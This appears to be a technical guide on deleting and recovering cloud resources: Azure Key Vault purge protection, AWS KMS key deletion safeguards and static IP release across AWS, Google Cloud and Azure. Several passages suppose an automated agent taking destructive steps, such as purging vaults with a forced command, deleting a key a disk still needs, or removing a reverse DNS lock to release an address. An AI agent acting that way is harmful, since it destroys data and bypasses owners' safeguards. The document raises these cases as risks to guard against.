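Applications can't use a deleted key, but anyone with the recover permission has 90 days to recover it. Purging the key removes it permanently, and anyone who can purge it may do so at any time while it is soft-deleted. The retention period therefore protects against a single mistake but not against a thorough cleanup or an attacker. An owner who discovers a suspicious deletion should recover the key first and investigate afterwards.

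A key may still be recoverable from a backup after a purge. A caller with the backup permission can save a key to a file and later restore it to a vault in the same subscription, although Microsoft notes that restrictions may apply. The caller must make the backup before the key is deleted, because a deleted key can't be backed up. AWS KMS has no such option for keys it generated.

In a vault with purge protection, the delete command still works, and applications that need the key begin to fail. The purge command returns an error. Purging the entire vault after deleting it fails too. Microsoft says that neither an administrator in any role nor Microsoft itself can override or disable purge protection. The retention period is fixed, so a customer can't shorten it to get around the protection.

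But purge protection keeps a deleted key only until the retention period ends. Azure then purges the key automatically, so an attacker who has deleted it only has to wait. The owner has 90 days to notice the deletion by default, but the retention period can be as short as seven days, the same as the shortest waiting period at AWS.

### An attack that deleted a key

In 2025, a company lost much of its Azure data to a group that Microsoft tracks as Storm-0501. *Storm-0501's evolving techniques lead to cloud-based ransomware* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the attackers took over an account with the highest role in the company's identity system and made it Owner of all the company's Azure subscriptions. They copied the data to their own systems, then began deleting disk snapshots, restore points, storage accounts and backups so that the company would have to pay to get its data back.

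Some deletions failed because the company had put locks on resources or set immutability policies, which prevent changes to stored files. The attackers removed several of these protections and continued deleting. For the storage that remained protected, they created a new key in a new vault, encrypted the data with that key and then deleted it. Soft delete keeps such a key recoverable for 90 days by default, so this form of extortion fails if the victim recovers the key in time.

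Soft delete alone might not have stopped the attackers, because an Owner can purge a vault. Microsoft doesn't mention a purge in its account. They may have been unable to purge the vault because Azure Storage accepts customers' keys only from vaults with purge protection. If that rule applied here, the attackers had to turn on purge protection and couldn't turn it off again.

The attack also shows why purge protection cannot be turned off once enabled. A sufficiently privileged account could remove the locks and immutability policies that failed, and the attackers had such an account. Microsoft advises customers to enable purge protection and keep the default 90-day retention period.

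### The price of purge protection

Purge protection cannot be turned off once it is enabled. A customer who enables it by mistake can delete the vault but then has to wait out the retention period.

The most common inconvenience is that a soft-deleted vault keeps its name, which must be unique across all Azure customers. Purging an unprotected vault frees the name, but a protected vault's name stays blocked for up to 90 days unless the team recovers the vault. The names of keys, secrets and certificates work the same way within a vault. If somebody deletes a secret called "db-password" from a protected vault, nobody can create another secret with that name until the period ends. The simplest fix is to recover the old secret and store the new password as its next version.

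Blocking a deleted vault's name also keeps programs that still refer to the vault from reaching someone else's vault under the same name. After the purge, another customer could presumably take the name.

Test systems suffer most from blocked names, because teams often delete and rebuild them under the same names. This has made purging a routine step. devopsabcs-engineering's *Lab 06*, an exercise for engineers, warns that soft-deleted vaults prevent a new deployment under the old name and teaches participants to purge them. Microsoft's *Task 01*, the cleanup step of a workshop, uses a single command for the purpose:

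```
azd down --purge --force
```

The first option makes the deletion permanent, and the second skips the confirmation prompt. That is convenient in a workshop, but an agent that copied the line into production could destroy every unprotected vault in the deployment before anyone could object.

Terraform, a widely used program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a text file, purges deleted vaults automatically by default, according to HashiCorp's code for its Azure component. HashiCorp is the company that makes Terraform. A person who runs `terraform destroy` may expect to have 90 days to recover a vault that has already been permanently deleted. For production vaults, owners should set `purge_soft_delete_on_destroy` to false and turn on purge protection, which doesn't depend on anyone's Terraform settings.

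Some customers have good reason to want deletion to be final. In *Key vault soft delete vs purge behaviors*, a post on HashiCorp's forum, a user needed to ensure that nobody could restore a deleted vault, because its secrets might otherwise reach the vault's next user. A company that destroys a key to erase a former customer's records has a similar need. With purge protection, both must wait at least seven days for the deletion to become permanent.

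Azure doesn't bill for soft-deleted objects in ordinary vaults, unless the object is a key in dedicated security hardware and someone used it in the previous 30 days.

### Services that insist on protection

These drawbacks explain why purge protection is optional for vaults in general. Azure services normally encrypt stored data with keys that Microsoft manages, but customers can supply their own from a vault, called customer-managed keys. According to Microsoft, most services that work with Key Vault require purge protection for customer-managed keys.

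Microsoft requires both soft delete and purge protection on a vault that holds customer-managed keys for Azure Storage, and *Configure customer-managed keys in the same tenant for a new storage account* repeats the rule for new accounts. Losing the customer's key would make the whole storage account unreadable. *Announcing Storage Service Encryption with customer managed keys GA* gives protection against ransomware as the reason for the requirement. Azure SQL also accepts customer-managed keys, and Microsoft presents soft delete and purge protection there as ways to reduce the risk of accidental or malicious deletion.

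The requirement doesn't cover keys that a company's own software uses directly. If a programmer writes an application that encrypts medical records with a key from Key Vault, Azure has no way of knowing what the key protects, and the vault works without purge protection. The same is true of vaults that hold only secrets. A customer who looks for unprotected vaults should start with these. This command turns on purge protection for an existing vault:

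```
az keyvault update --name VAULT --enable-purge-protection true
```

### What a recovered vault lacks

Recovering a deleted vault restores its keys, secrets and certificates, but not its role assignments or its subscriptions to Event Grid, a service that sends notifications when something happens to a resource. Azure deletes both with the vault and, according to Microsoft, the customer must create them again after recovery.

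A successful recovery can look like a failed one, because an application whose role was assigned on the vault itself will still get errors after the vault is back. A storage account with a customer-managed key has the same problem, because it needs a role in the vault to decrypt its data key. Roles assigned at a higher level, such as the vault's resource group, should still apply. Access policies are part of the vault's settings, so they should come back with it. As more customers create vaults with RBAC, more of them will have to rebuild access by hand after a recovery.

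The person who recovers the vault may not be able to do this. Key Vault Contributor can recover a vault but can't assign roles. That takes someone with a role such as Owner, User Access Administrator or Key Vault Data Access Administrator. A recovery plan should name both people, if they aren't the same. It should also include a list of the assignments, which an administrator has to save while the vault still exists:

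```
az role assignment list --scope VAULT_RESOURCE_ID
```

Missing notifications are easier to overlook than missing roles. An application without access fails visibly, but if an Event Grid subscription warned the team about expiring certificates, nobody will notice that it is missing until a certificate expires.

### Managed HSM

Azure also offers Managed HSM, which gives each customer security hardware that no other customer shares. Microsoft's *Managed HSM soft-delete overview* gives the same basic rules as for vaults. Soft delete is always on, the retention period is 7 to 90 days with a default of 90, and purge protection is optional. Managed HSM differs from vaults in its permissions and billing.

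In Managed HSM, the built-in Crypto User role can manage and delete keys, but purging or recovering deleted keys requires the Crypto Officer role, which allows no other work with keys. The two calls that destroyed a key in the earlier example would therefore need two roles. But according to Microsoft's *Local RBAC built-in roles for Managed HSM*, a Crypto Officer also controls all role assignments, and so could take on the other role and make both calls alone. Whole HSMs have less protection than whole vaults, because the Managed HSM Contributor role includes the right to purge HSMs, while Key Vault Contributor doesn't include the right to purge vaults.

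A soft-deleted HSM continues to cost its full hourly rate because Azure keeps the hardware reserved for the customer. In *How to disable Purge Protection for Azure Key Vault Managed HSM*, Sharma (August 2024) reported paying $76 a day for an unused HSM with purge protection and a 90-day retention period, which comes to $6,840 after deletion. In *Azure Key Vault Managed HSMs still charging*, rku asked how to stop such charges, and a Microsoft moderator answered in April 2025 that they would continue until the retention period ended. It makes sense to leave purge protection off or choose a seven-day retention period when creating a trial HSM, but if the HSM holds production keys, losing the data would be much worse than paying $6,840.

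## Finding out that a key is still needed before its waiting period ends

A waiting period protects a key only if someone learns in time that the key is still needed. Usually they find out when something fails, but that can happen months after the key stops working, because people rarely read some of the data it encrypts and some disks keep running for a long time without it. An owner therefore has to look for anything that still depends on the key before scheduling its deletion, as well as watch for failures afterwards.

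The advice from AWS and Google Cloud combines into this order:

1. List the disks, backups, databases and other resources that depend on the key.
2. Look up when anyone last used the key, and for what.
3. Disable the key. This stops all new use, and the owner can undo it at any time.
4. Watch for failures until every regular process has run at least once.
5. Schedule the deletion, with a long waiting period if possible.
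6. Have an alarm running that reports any attempt to use the key.
7. If the alarm fires, cancel the deletion, enable the key and find out what needed it.

Google Cloud warns that its version of these checks can't guarantee that nobody still needs a key version. Its checks also include finding out whether a law or contract requires the company to keep the data for a set time.

### Listing what depends on a key

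Google Cloud has a tool for the first step. According to Google Cloud's *View key usage*, it lists the resources that a key protects, with each one's project, type, location and creation date, and for most types the key version as well:

```
gcloud kms inventory search-protected-resources --keyname=KEY_NAME --scope=organizations/ORGANIZATION_ID
```

The tool lists resources rather than calls to the key, so it shows even a disk that hasn't needed its key for a year. But an empty list is weak evidence that a key is unused, because the tool covers only Google's own services and misses programs that call the key directly. It also leaves out some resource types, and new resources appear with a delay. For storage buckets, it shows that at least one file uses the key but not which.

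A caller who has the necessary role in only one project sees only that project's resources, even if the key protects disks in another. The output includes a notice about this, which an agent should treat as a reason to stop. Google tells customers not to disable or destroy a key version based on this list alone.

At AWS, the owner has to ask each service separately. These commands cover virtual disks, their snapshots and the key's grants, which are permissions that AWS services create on a key as they need them:

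```
aws ec2 describe-volumes --query "Volumes[?KmsKeyId=='KEY_ARN'].[VolumeId,State]"
aws ec2 describe-snapshots --owner-ids self --query "Snapshots[?KmsKeyId=='KEY_ARN'].SnapshotId"
aws kms list-grants --key-id KEY_ARN
```

The grants can reveal disks that the first command misses. When a customer creates a database in RDS, AWS's managed database service, the server underneath belongs to RDS. AWS describes three grants on the key in that case, one of which identifies both the disk and the database. The services retire these grants when the customer terminates the database. However, grants never expire by themselves, so an old one may remain after whatever needed it is gone.

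Each command covers one account and one Region. If the key's policy lets other accounts use the key, someone has to run the first two commands in those accounts too.

The owner must then move every resource still in use that depends on the key to another key while the old key still works. For most Google Cloud disks, a single command re-encrypts the disk's data key under a new KMS key without downtime, according to Google Cloud's *Protect resources with Cloud KMS keys*. At AWS, the owner can copy a snapshot under a new key and create a new disk from the copy.

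### Reading a key's past use

Until 2026, an AWS customer who wanted to know when anyone last used a key had to search CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls. This is manageable for the last 90 days, which CloudTrail keeps by default. Customers can search older logs only if they had already set up long-term storage for them.

On 27 April 2026, AWS (2026) announced that KMS now tracks the last use of every key. An operation named GetKeyLastUsage returns the time and type of the last cryptographic operation, along with the number of its entry in CloudTrail:

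```
aws kms get-key-last-usage --key-id KEY_ID
```

The web console shows the same date to anyone who is about to schedule a deletion. AWS's *Determine past usage of a KMS key* sets out several limits:

- KMS records only the last successful operation, with a delay of up to an hour.
- Each key in a multi-Region set has its own record, so a primary can look idle while a replica is busy.
- Tracking began on 23 April 2026 in most Regions. If the record is empty and the key is older than that, someone may have used the key earlier.

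The start date severely limits what the record can show. On 1 December 2026 it goes back only 222 days. If a company uses a key only in January, to produce its annual tax reports, neither the record nor CloudTrail's default 90-day history will show any use on that day. Only long-term logs would show the use in January. For keys created before the start date, the record can't cover a whole year until late April 2027.

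An empty record is therefore easy to misread, particularly for an agent told to find unused keys. AWS published a sample script that lists keys not used in a chosen number of days. The list includes every key with an empty record, whatever number the user chose. For these keys, the script prints the day tracking began, followed by an asterisk, as the date of last use. A program that ignores the asterisk will treat that day as the date the key was actually last used.

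### Blocking the deletion of recently used keys

The usage record also feeds a new policy condition, kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage, which counts the full days since a key's last successful use. This statement in a key's policy prevents anyone from scheduling its deletion until 91 days after the last use:

```
{
  "Sid": "KeepRecentlyUsedKey",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Principal": "*",
  "Action": "kms:ScheduleKeyDeletion",
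  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {
    "NumericLessThanEquals": {
      "kms:TrailingDaysWithoutKeyUsage": "90"
    }
  }
}
```

For a key without recorded use, AWS counts idle time from the key's creation or the start of tracking, whichever is later. With a limit of 365 days, nobody can delete such a key before 24 April 2027 in most Regions if it was created before tracking began, however long it has been idle.

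AWS's examples also block kms:DisableKey. This protects against a sudden outage, but it means the owner can't disable a recently used key as a test, or to shut out an intruder, without editing the policy first. Since disabling is reversible, it seems better to block only deletion and to control who may disable keys through ordinary permissions.

The condition is also unreliable when a key is disabled for that test, because KMS records only successful operations, and failed attempts to use the key don't reset the count. If an application tries and fails every night for 91 days, the policy above then permits the deletion. Only the logs can show whether anything still needs a disabled key.

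### Disabling the key and watching for failures

Each attempt to use a disabled key leaves a CloudTrail entry containing "DisabledException". AWS's *GetKeyLastUsage* advises owners to look for these entries before scheduling a deletion, because the date of last use may not reveal infrequent work that still needs the key. CloudTrail also shows who made each request.

The test should last until the least frequent process that might use the key has run. For many companies that means waiting past the end of a quarter, and for some, the end of the financial year. If that is too long to wait, someone can run the yearly process by hand while the key is disabled.

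Failures during the test can be hard to trace to the disabled key. A server whose disk is encrypted with that key may fail to start with the error "Client error on launch", which doesn't mention a key. According to AWS's *How do I resolve launch or start failures for an Amazon EC2*, missing permissions produce the same error. EventBridge, an AWS service that passes on events and can trigger an email, provides more useful information. When a disk can't attach because of its key, the event identifies the disk, the key and the key's state. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge events for Amazon EBS* notes that AWS doesn't save these events, so the owner must set up an EventBridge rule to catch them before the test begins.

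### Alarms during the waiting period

AWS's *Create an alarm that detects use of a KMS key pending deletion* describes an alarm for attempts to use a key during its waiting period. CloudTrail sends its log to CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, where a filter searches for the error that such an attempt produces:

```
{ $.eventSource = kms* && $.errorMessage = "* is pending deletion."}
```

A single match sets off the alarm, and AWS sends an email. The email doesn't name the key or the operation, so the recipient has to look them up in CloudTrail. AWS sends it only when the alarm changes from "OK" to "Alarm", so two keys that cause errors at the same time may produce only one email. Someone who cancels the deletion of the first key should check the log for other keys.

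This alarm goes off only if someone tries to use the key. Another kind reports the deletion request itself. One design published by AWS sends an email whenever a key is disabled or scheduled for deletion, and another cancels the deletion automatically. Automatic cancellation suits an account in which agents or scripts may schedule deletions but a person should make the final decision. To delete a key on purpose, that person has to suspend the cancellation rule.

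Google Cloud customers can likewise set an alert for when someone schedules a key version for destruction. Owners should have this kind of alert on every provider, because it is the only kind that goes off even if nothing tries to use the key.

### A disk that makes no calls

While an EBS volume (an AWS virtual disk) is attached to a server, it uses the data key held in that server's hardware, so it can go months or years without a call to KMS.

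Suppose a company has such a disk, a policy that blocks deletion of any key used in the past 90 days, and the alarm on attempted use, but no alarm on deletion requests. An agent is assigned to delete unused keys.

| Date | What happens | Days since last recorded use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2026 | An engineer attaches the disk, and KMS decrypts its data key | 0 |
| 31 July | The policy stops blocking deletion | 91 |
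| 1 December | The agent schedules the key's deletion with a 7-day window | 214 |
| By 9 December | KMS deletes the key | – |
| 20 December | Someone stops the server for an update and starts it again, and the disk can't attach | – |

All the safeguards work as AWS describes them. The usage record correctly gives 1 May as the last use. AWS's sample script, set to 180 days, would list the key as a candidate for deletion. The policy permits the request because the key has gone unused for 214 days, which is more than the policy's threshold of 90. No alarm fires between 1 and 9 December because the server reads and writes with the data key it already has. On 20 December the server needs KMS to decrypt the data key again, but the KMS key no longer exists. The disk's contents are lost, and so are its snapshots, unless somebody copied them under another key.

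A 30-day waiting period would have saved this disk, because the failed start on 20 December would have set off the alarm with 11 days left to cancel the deletion. If the update had happened in mid-January, the alarm would have come too late. A 365-day limit in the policy would also have saved the disk by blocking deletion until 2 May 2027, but it would fail for a disk that stays attached for more than a year.

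If the agent had disabled the key on 1 December instead, the server would still have failed on 20 December, but an administrator could have enabled the key and started the server again. This test works here only if the key stays disabled until the server stops and starts. A team that disabled the key on 1 November, saw no errors for a month and then scheduled the deletion would still have lost the disk. For disks, the test period should include a planned stop and start of every server that might use the key.

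The simplest protection is to list what depends on the key. The first of the three AWS commands above would have shown the attached disk on 1 December, in seconds. AWS says owners must check for disks and snapshots before deleting any key, however long ago the last call was. For a key known to protect production disks, denying deletion in the key's policy, without any condition about use, is safer still.

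### Saving the data while the disk stays attached

Between 9 and 20 December, the company could still have copied its files from the running server. An owner who discovers such a deletion should do the following:

1. Leave the server running and the disk attached, and suspend any automatic process that might stop the server or replace it.
2. If the waiting period hasn't ended, cancel the deletion and enable the key. Nothing else is necessary.
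3. If the key is gone, attach a second disk that uses a different key.
4. Stop the database or other programs that write to the old disk, but not the server, and copy the files across.
5. Attach the new disk to another server and check that the copy is complete before stopping the old one.

A snapshot doesn't help, because it would be encrypted with the same lost key. The files have to be copied through the running server, the only place where they are readable.

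Nobody can predict how long this opportunity will last. AWS says it may try to reattach a disk after routine maintenance, so the disk can fail even if the company never touches the server. The company should therefore copy the most valuable files first.

### Disks at Google Cloud and Azure

Owners are much more likely to notice that a disk still depends on a key at Azure than at AWS. Microsoft says that when a key is disabled, deleted or expired, every virtual server with a disk encrypted with that key shuts down automatically, and reads and writes generally begin to fail after an hour. An accidental deletion is therefore far more disruptive than at AWS, but the owner finds out on the first day, and Key Vault keeps the deleted key recoverable for at least seven days unless someone purges it.

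Google Cloud lets the customer choose. Once a key is disabled or destroyed, nobody can start a server with a disk under it, attach the disk elsewhere or take a snapshot. A server that is already running continues unless its owner selected a shutdown option when creating it:

```
gcloud compute instances create VM_NAME --key-revocation-action-type=stop
```

With this option, Google stops the server within seven hours. Even with Google Cloud's shortest usual waiting period, 24 hours, that leaves at least 17 hours to restore the key version. The server doesn't restart by itself afterwards. The option suits servers that can tolerate an interruption. A system that must never stop because of someone's mistake with a key needs a reliable list of what depends on each key instead.

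### Archives, yearly jobs and disaster-recovery copies

Disks are the best-documented example of something that needs a key but doesn't call KMS, but any data that people seldom read has the same problem. A program that keeps its own data key in memory also behaves like an attached disk, because AWS can't see how the program uses the data key after KMS returns it.

Archives can go unread for years. A company that must keep its accounts for ten years may open them only if an auditor asks. No realistic test period will show that such an archive still needs its key, so the owner has to know what the archive contains and which key protects it. Someone can confirm that a key protects the archive by trying to open one old file while the key is disabled.

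The gap between runs of a yearly job is longer than any waiting period, and a usage-based block may not protect the job's key either. If the job runs each January, a 90-day block ends in April or early May. An agent could then delete the key in June, and the job would not fail until its next run seven months later.

Disaster-recovery copies are the most dangerous of these, because a company needs them only after it has lost the original. If the key to those copies is gone, the company finds out when it has no other copy. Regular recovery drills would reveal the problem earlier, provided that they decrypt and read the data. A drill while the key is disabled is even better, because the company can then fix a failure by enabling the key.

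## Releasing a static IP address and trying to get it back

None of the three providers has a waiting period for IP addresses. Once a customer releases a static address, the provider can give it to someone else. AWS has a command to request a released address again, but it works only if the address hasn't been given to another customer. Google Cloud and Azure have no equivalent for ordinary addresses.

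### Detaching an address and releasing it

Detaching an address separates it from a server or load balancer but keeps it reserved for the customer, while releasing it ends the reservation. Traffic to a detached address no longer reaches anything, but the customer can attach it again at any time, to the same machine or a different one.

Detaching is safe only for static addresses, which AWS calls Elastic IP addresses. Many servers instead have a public address that the provider assigned automatically when they started, and they lose it when someone stops them. According to AWS's *How do I recover the public IP address or Elastic IP address*, customers can't recover an automatic address or convert it to an Elastic IP address. But Google Cloud, which calls automatic addresses ephemeral, lets customers make one static while the server still has it, without interrupting traffic. In *Restore external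 ip after resize my VM* (2017), a customer wanted an ephemeral address back. Google's support engineer answered that this was impossible and advised making the address static before stopping the server next time.

On Azure, a customer also loses an address by changing it from static to dynamic, although the change looks like an ordinary edit. This can happen only with the older Basic addresses, because the newer Standard addresses are always static. Microsoft scheduled Basic addresses for retirement on 30 September 2025.

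### The release call at AWS

One command releases an Elastic IP address:

```
aws ec2 release-address --allocation-id ALLOCATION_ID
```

The allocation ID is AWS's identifier for the reservation. According to AWS's *ReleaseAddress*, the result for an address in use depends on the customer's virtual network, or VPC:

- In the default VPC, which AWS creates for the customer, the call detaches the address and releases it.
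- In any other VPC, the call fails with the error "InvalidIPAddress.InUse" until someone detaches the address.

AWS's *Release an Elastic IP address* leaves out this difference and says only that the address must not be in use. A reader might expect an error in the default VPC and instead detach the address from a working server. Having to detach the address first in other VPCs is useful because detaching causes a visible outage that the owner can still reverse. This requirement won't stop an agent that responds to the error by detaching the address and trying again.

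### Asking AWS for the same address

To recover a released address, the former holder requests a new one and names the old address:

```
aws ec2 allocate-address --domain vpc --address 203.0.113.3
```

Customers can't recover a released address through the web console, so they have to use the command line or a program. Recovery fails if another AWS account already holds the address, or if it would put the customer over their Elastic IP address limit. A script that releases the wrong address and immediately reserves a replacement can block recovery by bringing the customer back up to that limit. The customer can then release the replacement and try again.

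Recovering an address doesn't restore its tags, the labels that customers use to sort their resources and sometimes to control access to them. The owner has to add the tags again and attach the address to its server.

The owner also has to know which address to ask for. A release request contains only the allocation ID, so regularly saving the output of `aws ec2 describe-addresses` is useful. Without a saved list, the owner may still find the old address in the company's DNS records or a partner's firewall rules.

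AWS promises no minimum time for recovery. AWS's *Securing Elastic IP addresses from accidental release* calls recovery "time sensitive and not guaranteed". The 30-minute pause before reuse, mentioned earlier, is something researchers observed and AWS could change. After the pause, AWS picks addresses from the pool at random. If the pool holds *N* free addresses and customers take *r* of them an hour, the chance that a particular one is still free after *t* hours is about

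e^(−*rt*/*N*)

*Measuring and Mitigating the Risk of IP Reuse on Public Clouds*, the 2022 study described earlier, implies a pool of about 2.7 million addresses in one large Region. If customers took 100 addresses a second, the former holder would have an 88% chance of getting the address back one hour after the pause and a 4% chance after a day. At 1,000 a second, the chance would be 26% after an hour. Both rates are assumptions, but Pauley and colleagues estimate that the largest cloud regions can reallocate at most a few thousand addresses a second. The former holder therefore has the best chance by trying at once, though trying the next day still costs nothing.

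### Google Cloud and Azure

At Google Cloud, releasing an address means deleting its entry. Google Cloud's *Reserve a static external IP address* explains that users can't release an address in use through the web console, but can through the command line or the API. The address then stays attached to its server or load balancer until someone deletes that resource.

This gives the owner a chance to repair the mistake. The address is presumably ephemeral after the release, so the owner should be able to make it static again:

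```
gcloud compute addresses create ADDRESS_NAME --addresses=IP_ADDRESS --region=REGION
```

Nobody should stop the server before this command succeeds, because servers generally lose ephemeral addresses when they stop.

An address that wasn't in use when released returns to Google's pool immediately. Customers can't request a particular external IPv4 address from that pool. In the forum thread *I mistakenly deleted or released an external static IP*, ekowreel asked how to recover a released address. Another member answered that there was no direct way, though a new reservation might happen to return the same address.

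Getting the same address back may be more likely than it sounds. In *How can I get new fresh Static IPs?*, a Google Cloud customer wanted new addresses for security scans but kept getting the old ones back. However, Pauley and colleagues cite a study that found Google's allocation consistent with random choice. Google doesn't guarantee either outcome, but an owner who has just lost an address can reserve a few new ones in the same project and region and see whether it comes back.

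Azure requires customers to detach an IP address before deleting it, and Microsoft warns that a deleted address can't be recovered. In *Public IP address o a VM in Azure changed*, Vilela (2023) asked for an old address back because outside systems could no longer connect to a server. A Microsoft employee replied that neither the customer nor Azure Support could reassign it.

A company may even have trouble finding out which address it lost. According to Microsoft's *Maintaining Azure Public IP Inventory by Retrieving Exact Deleted Public IP*, the log entry for a deletion contains the name of the deleted resource but not its numerical address. Microsoft suggests an automatic process that saves every address while it still exists. Without this record, the company may keep a lost address in its inventory and later investigate an attack from a server that belongs to another customer.

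| | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a caller release an address in use? | Yes in the default VPC, otherwise only after detaching it | Yes, except in the web console | Only after detaching it |
| When does the address become available to others? | After a short pause, which AWS doesn't guarantee | When nothing uses it any more | After deletion |
| Can the former holder ask for it by number? | Yes, while it is free | No | No |

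### What stops working

Some of the things that depend on a static address are easy to repair, and others are out of the former holder's control:

- **DNS records.** The company can usually point its own domain names to a new address within hours.
- **Allowlists.** These are firewall rules that admit traffic only from listed addresses. Each partner has to change its own rule, and until then the company's requests fail.
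- **Certificates and licences.** Microsoft's *Public IP addresses* mentions certificates linked to an address, which the company has to replace. ekowreel expected to lose a purchased website theme that was connected to the old address.
- **Mail reputation.** Receiving mail servers judge a sender partly by its address's history. The former holder loses the good record it had built up, and the new address may come with a stranger's bad one.
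- **Apps and devices.** If a mobile app has the address in its code, the company has to publish an update and every user has to install it. Some devices may never receive one.

A replacement address can bring other problems from its previous use. *Cloud Watching* (2023), a study of attacks on cloud servers, found that attackers treated identical neighbouring services differently, for example by trying more passwords on one than on another. Pauley and colleagues add that the new holder may have to pay for outgoing traffic sent in reply to requests meant for the previous holder.

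### What the next holder receives

The 2022 study is the best evidence of what happens to a released address. Its researchers received 5 million cloud messages from four AWS services. The most sensitive came from SNS, which forwards a company's messages to subscribers. A subscriber can be a bare IP address, and SNS keeps sending to that address after the customer has released it. Pauley and McDaniel's *Securing Cloud Services against Squatting Attacks* describes one case in which the researchers received the real-time locations and personal details of a social services organisation's employees and clients. Customers also keep paying for these forgotten subscriptions.

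Other traffic came from databases, web services and mobile apps whose makers had shut down the server but left the code that contacted it running. Much of this traffic was unencrypted. The exploitable domains the study found included 23 of the 1,000 most popular, so an attacker could have taken over part of a trusted website.

The company that released the address may never notice any of this, because the data travels directly from its customers or services to the new holder without passing through the company's security tools. Pauley and McDaniel's *Cloud Squatting* acknowledges that whether criminals collect such data in practice is an open question. The researchers also rented addresses in bulk, so their results show how much an attacker could gather from many companies but not how likely any one company is to be a victim. Most new holders probably ignore the stray traffic.

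A forgotten allowlist entry could also let the address's new holder into a partner's system. Pauley and colleagues say nobody has yet observed such an attack. The attacker would have to be assigned the right address and then work out which systems allow it. The researchers point out that this becomes easier if one service is known to allowlist many customers' addresses, since the attacker can test every new address against that service.

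### Slowing down reuse

Old references last much longer than the pause before reuse. Pauley and colleagues examined three years of web requests to recycled AWS addresses and fitted a curve to the lifetimes of the references behind them, with a typical duration of about 180 days. A provider can't leave scarce addresses empty for that long, but it can be more careful about who gets them next. Their paper compares four ways of choosing:

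- **Random choice** is what the large providers appear to use. An attacker can rent an address for a few minutes, give it back and draw another.
- **Least recently used** means that the provider hands out the address that has been free the longest. This would also help someone who released an address by mistake, because it would go to the back of the queue.
- **Tagging** means that customers first get back addresses they held before. An attacker with one account keeps seeing the same few.
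- **Scan segmentation** adds a comparison of how long customers keep their addresses, which also works against an attacker with many accounts.

Scan segmentation relies on the fact that an attacker has to give addresses back quickly to see many of them cheaply. When a customer releases an address at time *s* after holding it for a time *d*, the provider stores a cooldown time

*c* = *s* + *αd*

where *α* is a constant that the provider chooses. When a customer with an average holding time *D* asks for an address at time *t*, the provider first looks for one that this customer used to hold. If there is none, it picks the free address with the smallest value of

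|*c* − *t* − *αD*|

For an attacker who keeps each address for ten minutes, *D* is close to zero, so the provider picks an address whose cooldown is about to end, usually one that someone held briefly or released long ago. If *α* is 1 and a company held an address for three years, the provider tends not to give it to such an attacker until about three years after the company releases it.

In simulations where 10% of releases left a reference behind, an attacker with unlimited accounts found 83.8% fewer exploitable references under scan segmentation than under random choice. Tagging alone reduced the number by 46.0%, and it started to become less effective once the attacker had more than 20 accounts. The results largely held with 31 days of real records from Google's computing clusters.

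No major provider had adopted scan segmentation when the paper came out in February 2025. One drawback is that honest new customers also start with *D* at zero, so they would get more of the addresses that attackers had recently used. Pauley and colleagues suspect that providers are also reluctant to take responsibility for references their customers forgot. The technical obstacle is small, because AWS already records each address's previous holder.

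For now, customers mainly have to protect themselves. In response to the 2022 study, Amazon said it would warn customers who subscribe an Elastic IP address directly to SNS, and would search for existing subscriptions like this. These measures help with SNS, but not with a partner's firewall or an old app that still refers to a released address.

### Rules and locks against release

At AWS, the most direct protection is a policy that denies the release call. Applied as a service control policy, it can cover many accounts in an organisation at once. AWS's own example protects addresses with the tag "Production". The reverse is safer, because it protects every address that nobody has explicitly marked as disposable:

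```
{
  "Sid": "KeepAddressesByDefault",
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "ec2:ReleaseAddress",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:elastic-ip/*",
  "Condition": {
    "StringNotEquals": {"aws:ResourceTag/Disposable": "yes"}
  }
}
```

This version also protects a recovered address, which comes back without tags. AWS's version would leave the address unprotected until someone tagged it again. An agent that must obey either rule shouldn't have permission to change the tags. The owner can test the rule by adding `--dry-run` to the release command, preferably on a spare address. "UnauthorizedOperation" means the rule works, and "DryRunOperation" means the caller could have released the address.

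AWS can also lock an address to an account, so that even an administrator's release request fails. AWS's *Why can't I disassociate or release my Elastic IP address* describes two causes. A customer can have the address locked as a precaution and must then ask AWS Support to unlock it. Setting up reverse DNS, a record that maps the address to a name and that mail servers often check, can also lock the address for as long as the record exists.

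A lock that only AWS Support can remove protects an address better than a reverse DNS record does, because a person at AWS has to act before anyone can release the address. Anyone with the right permission can remove a reverse DNS record with one API call. An agent that looks up the error message will find instructions for removing the record, so it could do that and then release the address.

Azure customers can put a lock on the address itself:

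```
az lock create --name keep-address --lock-type CanNotDelete --resource-group GROUP --resource ADDRESS_NAME --resource-type Microsoft.Network/publicIPAddresses
```

The attackers in the Storm-0501 case removed several locks of this kind, so locks protect better against mistakes than against a determined intruder. Prowler, a cloud security tool, recommends locks for critical addresses along with an alert for every deletion. An alert could reach an AWS customer in time to recover the address, but an Azure customer would only learn sooner that it is gone.

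Google Cloud customers can give an agent a custom role that leaves out the permission compute.addresses.delete.

### Addresses that stay with the customer

A company can avoid the shared pool by bringing its own address range to the cloud, which all three providers support. An address released from that range returns to the company's own pool, and no other customer can get it. Any service that was using the address still fails, but the company can assign the same address again.

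The main obstacle to bringing your own address range is getting one, because IPv4 addresses are scarce and networks generally don't accept routes for blocks smaller than 256 addresses. Running costs are less of a problem, since Microsoft doesn't charge for hosting a customer's range and AWS's *Define public IPv4 allocation strategy with IPAM policies* lists lower address costs as a reason to bring one.

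Smaller companies can reserve a block of addresses that belongs to the provider. Azure calls this a public IP address prefix and limits it to 16 addresses by default. Customers can request a specific address from their prefix, so a deleted address should be recoverable as long as the prefix exists. AWS sells similar blocks through IPAM, its address management service.

Since November 2025, AWS customers have also been able to require that new Elastic IP addresses come from chosen pools. Application teams can't override this rule, according to AWS's *Amazon VPC IPAM now supports policies to enforce IP allocation strategy* (2025). But if the customer allows overflow and the chosen pool runs out, AWS supplies an address from its own pool, without this protection.

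### Why scripts release idle addresses

According to AWS's *How do I identify, monitor, and optimize my VPC public IPv4 usage?*, AWS has charged $0.005 an hour for every public IPv4 address since 1 February 2024, whether or not the address is in use. That is $43.80 a year per address. A company with 1,000 forgotten addresses pays $43,800 a year for them, so it makes sense to look for them.

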